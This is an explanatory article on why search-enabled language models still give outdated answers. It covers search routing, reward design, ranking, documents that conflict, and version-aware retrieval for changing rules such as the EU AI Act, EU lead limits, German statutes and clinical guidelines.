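Wired called the denials expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagrees, because when its researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attribute the denials to the routing system, the software that decides whether a question justifies the delay and expense of a search. Marcus thinks OpenAI patched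 the problem by hand.

Repeating the question once can't settle this, especially since far more coverage existed by 5 January and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its routing works. Under either explanation, the cutoff made a search necessary but didn't prevent one. Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a different reason for its error, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

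Surprising events make it harder to decide whether to search. If the system relies on the model's confidence, it is unlikely to search when the model is confident that Maduro is president, and the claim that American forces captured him looks like a false premise. This can also happen with less recent news. On 6 January, in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had won the 2025 prize. ChatGPT persisted in a false claim about recent history.

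In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* reported a journalist's informal test of three chatbots on five questions about recent products and events. ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two. Claude named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone, although it had search enabled and the iPhone 18 Pro was out. Five questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but Claude's error shows that a chatbot with access to search can still give a stale answer.

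### When a search is worth its cost

Fifteen months after the cutoff, the name in the model's memory has a 27% chance of being out of date, assuming the post changes hands every four years on average. Let *L* be the cost of giving a wrong name and *S* the cost of a search, including the delay. If a search always finds the right name, it avoids an average loss of 0.27*L*, so it pays when

0.27*L* > *S*.

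Searching is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost more than about 3.7 times as much as the search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the cost of the search, *S*. Based on typical prices, it counts one search call as 500 tokens written by the model, and each token the model reads as a quarter of a written token. A search that adds 4,000 tokens of documents would then cost as much as 1,500 written tokens, or 1.5 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million. At that price, the search is worthwhile if a wrong name would cost the user more than about 6 cents, as it would for anyone addressing a formal letter to the chair.

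The same formula gives the point after the cutoff at which a search starts to pay.

| Cost of an error, compared with a search | Search pays from |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 years after the cutoff |
| 4 times | 14 months |
| 10 times | 5 months |
| 100 times | 15 days |

Real searches can fail to correct a stale answer, and they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a search corrects a share *a* of stale answers and spoils a share *b* of current ones. The condition becomes

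(0.27*a* − 0.73*b*)*L* > *S*.

If *a* is 90% and *b* is 5%, searching is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 4.8 times as bad as having to search. One month after the cutoff, the chance of a stale name is only about 2%, so the same search would spoil more answers than it corrected and would be a bad choice even if it took no time or resources.

### Rewards for searching at the right time

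A developer can train a model to make this decision, but a reward for right answers alone does little to help. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that two attempts with the same final answer get the same reward even if one needed no search and the other ran several. *AdaSearch* (2025) has the model first reason about whether its own knowledge is enough, then either answer or search. For comparison, its researchers also train a model with an extra reward for the decision itself:

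reward = *correct* + α × *appropriate*.

Here *correct* is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer. *Appropriate* is 1 if the model searches when its success rate without searching, *p*, is below a set level ρ, or if it doesn't search when *p* is at least ρ.

*Search-G1* assigns credit more finely. When the model searches, it earns credit for using the documents, and the amount depends on how much it needed them. When it answers directly, it earns credit if its own knowledge was sufficient. The method also penalizes repeated searches, up to a limit. Training changes what the model knows, so the method periodically recalculates which questions need a search.

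These rewards teach a model to search when it doesn't know an answer, which is different from searching when the answer may have changed. Suppose the reference answer in the training set, Lindqvist, dates from early 2025, and the model gives it in nine attempts out of ten. With ρ at 50% and α at 0.2, a right answer earns 1.2 without a search and 1.0 with one, so the model learns not to search on a question where it will later need to. If the developer updates the reference answer to Ek, *p* falls to zero and a right answer found by searching earns 1.2. The training questions therefore need to include facts that changed after the model's cutoff.

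*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several other methods with the same aim. IKEA favours right answers that use fewer searches and trains on a balanced mix of questions the model can and can't answer alone. FrugalRAG teaches the model when to stop searching. R1-Searcher++ rewrites retrieved facts so that the model can memorise them and search less. Searching less saves money when the facts never change, but a model that memorised Lindqvist's name this way would have a new source of stale answers.

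### Writing the query and ranking the results

A model can be right to search and still give a stale answer because its query was poor. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. Luna ran one search, which was limited to PayPal's website and included Chriss's name. It got 18 results, opened none, and answered that Chriss was CEO.

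A query that includes the old officeholder's name tends to return pages about that person. "Maria Lindqvist rail regulator chair" will find profiles and speeches from her time in office, while "rail regulator new chair appointed" has a better chance of finding Ek. Hu and colleagues also list wrong dates as a common fault in queries. A model that assumes the current year is the year its data ends may add "2025" to a query about 2026.

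The search engine then has to rank the results, and old pages often match a question as well as new ones. Ouyang and colleagues measured this with monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024. They used software to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and a language model to turn each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, and they tested 10,000 of them. Their search engine covered both old and new versions of the articles.

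| Ranking method | Current version in top five | Outdated version in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 87% | 88% |
| Relevance, with older pages marked down | 70% | 50% |

Ranking older pages lower removed many outdated versions, but it also reduced the share of current versions the engine retrieved by 17 percentage points. A page's age is an imperfect guide because a fact can stay true long after someone writes it down. The announcement of Ek's appointment would date from December 2025, and a ranking that favours new pages might place it below an August 2026 article that mentions Lindqvist in passing. Two other ranking systems, which compare the meaning of the question with that of the passage, still put an outdated passage in the top five more than half the time.

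### When the documents don't contain the answer

Next, the model has to judge whether the results answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. The study found that models abstained less when given documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
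|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

These figures combine questions whose documents contained the answer with questions whose documents didn't. Models should abstain less on the first group, so the table can't show how much unhelpful documents increased guessing. Joren and colleagues looked at the second group separately and found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. They suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence, but they didn't test this explanation. Leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents, sometimes because the documents supplied one missing step and the model knew the rest.

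Xie and colleagues later ran a more direct test. Half of their 1,188 questions have no definite answer, so no search can supply one. For example, one asks who will win the 2030 World Cup, and another asks for the capital of "Georgia", which could mean the country or the American state. They tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Like AbstentionBench, they counted caveats as abstentions.

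With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while appropriate abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models abstained on an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. On questions about future events and unsolved problems, their average didn't fall (63.1% without search and 63.5% with it). The later study supports the 2024 finding, but the effect was small for most of these models.

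More searching can make a model more likely to answer questions that have no known answer. Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but it continued to abstain less often on unanswerable ones. Models abstained more often when the results included a document stating that the answer was unknown. For a question about the rail regulator, a notice that the post is vacant could have the same effect.

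None of this helps when a search finds only an old page. A 2025 page naming Lindqvist as chair counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which deliberately allows documents to contain a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that models often expressed uncertainty when the search returned neither the current nor the outdated passage, but often gave confident wrong answers when it returned only the outdated one.

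### Old and new documents together

A search for the chair may return one page naming Ek and another naming Lindqvist. Ouyang and colleagues tested this kind of conflict by giving models the current passage and two irrelevant ones, then adding the outdated passage. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information.

| Passages and order | Llama 3.1 70B: right | Wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong |
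|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage | 93% | 4% | 89% | 5% | 77% | 4% |
| Outdated passage added, most relevant first | 81% | 15% | 69% | 19% | 54% | 20% |
| Outdated passage added, newest first | 88% | 9% | 69% | 24% | 41% | 36% |
| Outdated passage added, oldest first | 74% | 20% | 64% | 23% | 62% | 13% |

In the remaining cases, the model said it didn't know. When the most relevant passage came first, a single outdated passage lowered the share of right answers by 12 to 23 percentage points. The best order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen2.5-7B did best with it last.

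The extra text alone doesn't explain these errors, since adding irrelevant passages did little harm. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that keep notes on past conversations. Its researchers replaced an unrelated note with an obsolete version of the relevant one, keeping the total length the same. Both models became less accurate, and whenever the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the obsolete value. The researchers recommend marking superseded notes as inactive while keeping a record of when they were valid.

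Newer models seem to handle outdated pages better but have trouble with other kinds of conflict. Hu and colleagues gave models the documents needed to answer each of their 144 questions, then added different kinds of misleading documents. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Misleading documents added | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
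| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus redated and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 points. In earlier benchmarks, the newest document nearly always had the right answer, so a model could succeed just by choosing it. This fails if the newest result is a September 2026 article about the chair of a *regional* rail board, or a 2025 profile of Lindqvist that a website has republished with a 2026 date. The models relied heavily on dates and web domains to choose between documents. When the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated documents without changing their text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the domains of the correct documents with those of the redated or fabricated ones lowered it by 23.6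 points.

Asking a model to check each document's relevance and reliability before answering helped in some cases. When redated and fabricated pages were present and addresses were visible, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. But it lowered the accuracy of a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

Hu and colleagues also traced errors in live web searches by the two most accurate systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether the search results contained the necessary evidence, then asked the model again, first with only the right documents and then with the other results added. If the model succeeded with the right documents alone but failed when the others were added, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction was the main cause of failure, ahead of failing to find the evidence, so better search engines alone would leave many of these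 errors in place.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

A model can also retrieve the right page and still give the old answer. Walters and colleagues studied this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models that disclosed one. The facts included footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. For each question, all seven model configurations got the same ten search results and could open any of the pages.

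Models often answered from the snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each result. They gave a stale answer 6.4% of the time when they opened no page and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. For sports questions, the figures for the open models were 20.2% and 2.1%. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since Qwen3-8B, the least accurate, opened no page in 76% of its searches, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

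A separate experiment gives better evidence that reading the page matters. On 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the right page among the search results and none when the researchers put that page in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it still accepted some outdated claims with the correct page in its prompt.

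Walters and colleagues estimated which club a model favoured at each layer of its network before it named a footballer's team. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club led partway through the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the end, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. The prompt also contained a sentence stating the old club, so the model's memory wasn't the only thing competing with the page. Someone who asks, "Is Maria Lindqvist still chair?" creates a milder version of the same problem by putting the old name in the question.

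The position of the question may matter too. In a long search, the model reads the question first and the documents later. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of the attempts (26%).

Retrieved documents are sometimes more out of date than the model's memory. A model trained on data to June 2025 might correctly remember Lindqvist's appointment, then retrieve a 2021 page naming her predecessor. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that outdated documents can overturn a model's correct answers. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. Always trusting documents over memory would therefore introduce some stale answers while removing others.

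### What retrieval leaves to disclose

A successful search gives the model more recent information than its training data, but the answer can still be out of date. If the model finds a two-week-old page that names Ek, the chance that he has since left is about 1% under the same four-year assumption. If the page is six months old, the chance is about 12%. The relevant date is when someone last confirmed the fact, which may be much earlier than the date a website displays.

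What the model should disclose depends on what happened during the search:

| Result of the search | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| A recent, reliable page names Ek | "Tomas Ek, according to the regulator's website on 3 September 2026." |
| Only an old page turns up | "The latest source I found is from May 2025 and names Maria Lindqvist. She may have left since." |
| Two pages conflict | "A December 2025 announcement names Tomas Ek. A later article mentions Maria Lindqvist as chair, but it may be out of date." |
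| The model didn't search | "Maria Lindqvist was chair as of June 2025, when my training data ends. I haven't checked for changes." |

A date qualifier has to apply to the claim that may be out of date. CJR calls Perplexity's reply about Maduro technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025", but those words applied only to the statement that he was still president. The reply also denied the invasion outright and suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

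A citation doesn't replace a date either. When Walters and colleagues asked models for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A reader would usually have found the mistake by opening the link, but would have been misled if they took the citation as proof without checking it.

Asking for a clear verdict may help. Most of Walters and colleagues' prompts required a final line in a fixed format, with "CANNOT VERIFY" as one option. In a separate check, adding this requirement lowered the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. The check didn't separate the effect of the fixed format from the effect of allowing the model to admit uncertainty.

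The main accuracy scores in these experiments give no credit for stating the date of the evidence, so they don't measure how often models with search tools tell users how recent their information is. Training rewards that check only a name also give no credit for the date.

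## Answering questions about rules that change

A recent, reliable page is usually enough to establish who chairs a regulator, but it may not be enough to establish what the law requires. A tax threshold, safety limit or clinical guideline can have several versions, and an old version may still apply to some cases. Suppose a country lets people earn €12,000 tax-free in 2025 and €12,300 in 2026. Someone filling in a 2025 tax return in May 2026 needs the older figure, so a search that always prefers the newest page gives the wrong answer.

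Legislatures also adopt rules long before they take effect, and most news coverage appears at adoption, while the old rule is still in force. Rules differ between countries too, and questions about them often don't sound time-sensitive. "Does this worker need a medical check?" looks like a question about medicine, so it is less likely to prompt a search than "Who is the chair now?"

### When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin

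The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

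| High-risk systems | Original start date | Start date since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A model can make mistakes even when it uses the Official Journal, if it reads only part of the text. Recital 40, in the explanatory part of the amending regulation, gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for all the high-risk duties. A model that relied on that recital alone would report a two-year delay for products, when the delay was one year.

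Suppose a company that sells a biometric system covered by Annex III asks in October 2026 whether it has to comply yet. These invented replies show how a model could go wrong:

| Basis for the reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| Data to June 2025, no current date | "Not yet. The duties apply from 2 August 2026." |
| Data to June 2025, with the current date | "Yes. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026." |
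| Data to May 2026, with the current date | "Probably, unless the proposed delay became law." |
| A search that finds only older guidance | "Yes, since 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's website." |

In this case, having the current date makes the model's answer worse. The model compares the two dates correctly but answers that the company is already late. That was never true, because the amendment took effect six days before the duties would have started. To avoid the mistake, the model would have to account for the possibility that the start date might have changed.

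A model with data to May 2026, such as Claude Opus 5, could know that the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. But Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, didn't settle the final text until June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that they replaced the conditional date in the Commission's proposal with fixed ones. The model could therefore remember a conditional date that never became law.

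Searching doesn't reliably solve the problem, because pages that were accurate in 2024 are still online. *Long awaited EU AI Act becomes law*, from the law firm White & Case, and *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, both give 2 August 2026 for most provisions. White & Case later published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so a model that chooses sources by web domain could rely on either of the firm's alerts. The date on a page can also mislead. DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act* shows the original July 2024 text with a retrieval date of 18 June 2026, which makes the text look recent.

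A model that finds the newer guidance could make the opposite mistake and report that the whole Act has been delayed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendment delayed one part of the Act and expanded another. New systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video have had to meet the Act's transparency rules since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Two new prohibitions also start on 2 December.

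An adequate answer contains the rule, its version, the date it applies from and the date of the check:

"If your system falls under Annex III, the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They apply from 2 December 2027, under Article 113 of the AI Act as amended on 27 July 2026. I checked the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, on 7 October 2026. Older guidance gives the previous start date, 2 August 2026."

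The model could also give the version's identifier, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows as 02024R1689-20260727. The last eight digits are the date of the consolidated text, so a reader can check whether there is a newer version.

### A limit adopted years before it applies

The example of blood lead limits shows that even researchers can easily confuse when a rule is adopted with when it applies. Pęzik and colleagues criticise Llama 3.1 70B for answering from American standards without acknowledging that the EU limit is now 15 micrograms per decilitre (100 millilitres) of blood. But *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024) sets a longer timetable for that limit.

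| Period | Binding EU limit, in micrograms per 100 ml |
|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 deadline for national laws | 70 |
| From then until 31 December 2028 | 30 |
| From 1 January 2029 | 15 |

The old limit of 70 comes from the European Union's *Council Directive 98/24/EC* (1998). When Pęzik and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, EU law still allowed countries to keep it. The 15-microgram limit will not apply until 2029. An announcement from 26 February 2024, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), may show how the mistake arose, because it describes a cut from 70 to 15 and mentions the interim limit of 30 only in brackets. A person or model that left out the interim limit would report the wrong limit for almost five years.

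Llama's reply could still have led to harm, because an employer can't decide whether to act from the limit alone. The Directive requires medical surveillance of any worker with more than 9 micrograms, so a European worker with 15 needs it now despite being below the limit of 30. For women of childbearing age, surveillance starts above 4.5 micrograms, or above the national reference value if there is one.

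Pęzik and colleagues also don't say which country the workers were in. If they were in the United States, American standards were the right ones to use, and a new European limit would not make them outdated. If the question named no country, the model should have asked for one or stated which country's rules it was using. It should also have given its cutoff date, which was before the EU adopted the Directive.

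A model with training data from later in 2024 could know the whole timetable. It would need only the current date to change its answer from 70 to 30 and then to 15, without searching or estimating how quickly such facts change. It should still check, because legislators can amend a timetable before it fully takes effect, as the AI Act shows.

Secondary sources also disagree about when the interim limit began. The Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026) gives 10 April 2026, while *Workers' safety*, from the battery industry association EUROBAT, gives 19 March. The Directive requires countries to have national laws in force by 9 April. The Irish date could be correct for Ireland, but EUROBAT presents its date as applying across the EU. EUROBAT's date may be a mistake, since the Directive appeared in the Official Journal on 19 March 2024.

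### Tests on amended laws

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, test whether models choose the right version of German law. Their 312 questions cover six statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Fiscal Code. Legal experts validated the questions, which Gemini 3 Pro generated from successive versions of the same provisions. Each question depends on a substantive change, such as a new deadline, amount or right, so knowing only what the two versions share isn't enough to answer it.

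Some questions depend on a law that changed after the model's cutoff. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025, and the landlord insists on a signed letter. The landlord would have been right before 1 January 2025, but the amended law accepts an email. Nothing in the question suggests that the rule is new.

Other questions depend on an older version of the law. Suppose that in March 2017 a police officer suspected a driver of being drunk and ordered a blood sample without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 would have allowed it, so a model that applies today's law gets the answer wrong.

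Prior and colleagues compared models with no retrieval, with ordinary web search, and with two retrieval systems that admit only the version of a law in force on the date of the events. Without retrieval, models did much worse on laws amended after their cutoff. Web search helped inconsistently and often led models to apply newer law to older events. Both date-filtered systems substantially improved performance on all types of question. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on recent amendments and three newer models on older law, so differences in results between the two groups of questions are partly due to the different models.

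A preference for new documents may contribute to the web-search errors. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added false publication dates to passages without changing their content. Language models ranked passages higher when the added dates were recent. That preference helps with a question about the current chair but hurts with a question about a traffic stop in 2017.

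*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found the same tendency on a large benchmark drawn from court judgments, where models often applied newer provisions when an earlier law governed. Simple hints about which law applies over time substantially improved the results, so some of these models evidently had the legal knowledge but didn't use it unless prompted. A model's general reasoning ability did not consistently predict its performance.

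The reference answers that Prior and colleagues print include useful disclosure. The tenancy answer names the provision, the version in force in February 2025 and the date it changed. A grader who checked only the yes-or-no answer would give no credit for these details.

### Updated clinical guidelines

A model can misapply a rule even when it has the right document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to clinical guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each reply recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything relevant in the new guidance.

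| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Within these families, larger models did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognising a change and fully applying it barely narrowed. Even with the new evidence in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clinically incorrect recommendation 8.4% of the time. These results measure errors that can occur after a search has found the right guideline.

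Qwen3-4B failed to apply the updated guidance fully in 41.5% of cases. Only 5.9% of its replies kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new guidance, so these two problems account for at most about a quarter of its failures. Other replies left out a condition, gave a recommendation the wrong strength, or applied it to the wrong patients. Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full.

Some omissions were minor, but others made the advice wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 300 replies and considered 144 incomplete. Of those, 61 were also clinically incorrect. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence, clinical correctness rose by 2.4 percentage points and retention of outdated content fell by 1.6 points. The share of replies that fully applied the change rose by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

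Qwen3-4B's performance also varied with the type of change. When a new recommendation replaced an old one, the model identified the replacement 94.5% of the time but applied it fully only 41.1% of the time. It was more likely to keep outdated content when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of its advice (10.7%) than when it added a new recommendation (3.0%). A change from "should" to "may" can alter treatment even though nearly all the words stay the same.

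A model can correctly answer a question about a new guideline without having learned the guideline. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models sometimes followed recommendations published after the models were released. One 2025 recommendation resembled advice in a 2019 consensus paper on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, so a model could have learned it from the earlier paper. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) partly avoids this problem by pairing guidelines on the same topic and looking for direct changes between them.

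None of Zeng and colleagues' three measures requires a model to name the guideline or its date.

### Retrieving the version in force on a given date

Version-aware retrieval stores every version of a rule with the dates on which it took effect and ceased to have effect. The system works out the relevant date, *d*, from the question and keeps only versions for which

start date ≤ *d* < end date.

It then searches those versions for relevant passages. For the traffic stop on 3 March 2017, the filter removes the amended provision because its start date is 24 August, so the model can't choose the newer law from the search results.

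The AI Act requires another step because the amended text is already in force, but some of its duties do not apply yet. After choosing the version, the system has to compare *d* with the application date given in that version.

| Date in question | Version in force | Do the Annex III duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Original | No, they start on 2 August 2026 |
| 7 October 2026 | Amended | No, they start on 2 December 2027 |
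| 3 December 2027 | Amended, unless changed again | Yes |

The first row helps someone judge advice a lawyer gave that July. A system that stored only the current text would make advice that was correct then look mistaken.

Retrieval can also take several steps. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) criticises earlier legal retrieval systems for searching only once and not filtering by date. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model that searches repeatedly for the provision in force at the relevant time. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, which instead trains small add-ons for different legal periods and chooses among them for each question. LexTempus can't cover a new law until that law appears in its training data, whereas a retrieval system needs only the new text.

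The filter depends on a complete and current collection. The latest version of a law normally has no end date, but this shows only that the collection contains no later version. If an operator last updated a collection on 20 July 2026, the original Article 113 would still pass the filter in October. The system should store the date of its last check and disclose it when a question concerns a later date. A complete collection can also be hard to build. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used unofficial texts from a private website.

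Choosing *d* can be a legal question. In the tenancy case, *d* is the date of the tenant's objection, not the date of the lease. Under the AI Act, the high-risk duties generally cover a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, the supplier must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A company that asks about its "existing system" hasn't said when it released the system or how much the design has changed since, and no document will show this. The model has to ask, or give a separate answer for each possibility.

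A date filter also cannot decide which legal category applies. The same amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A system that retrieved the current Article 113 to answer a question about a factory robot would be using the wrong law, even though the date it found was correct. For lead, the filter could return the correct EU directive, but the employer's exact obligations depend on national law, which may be stricter.
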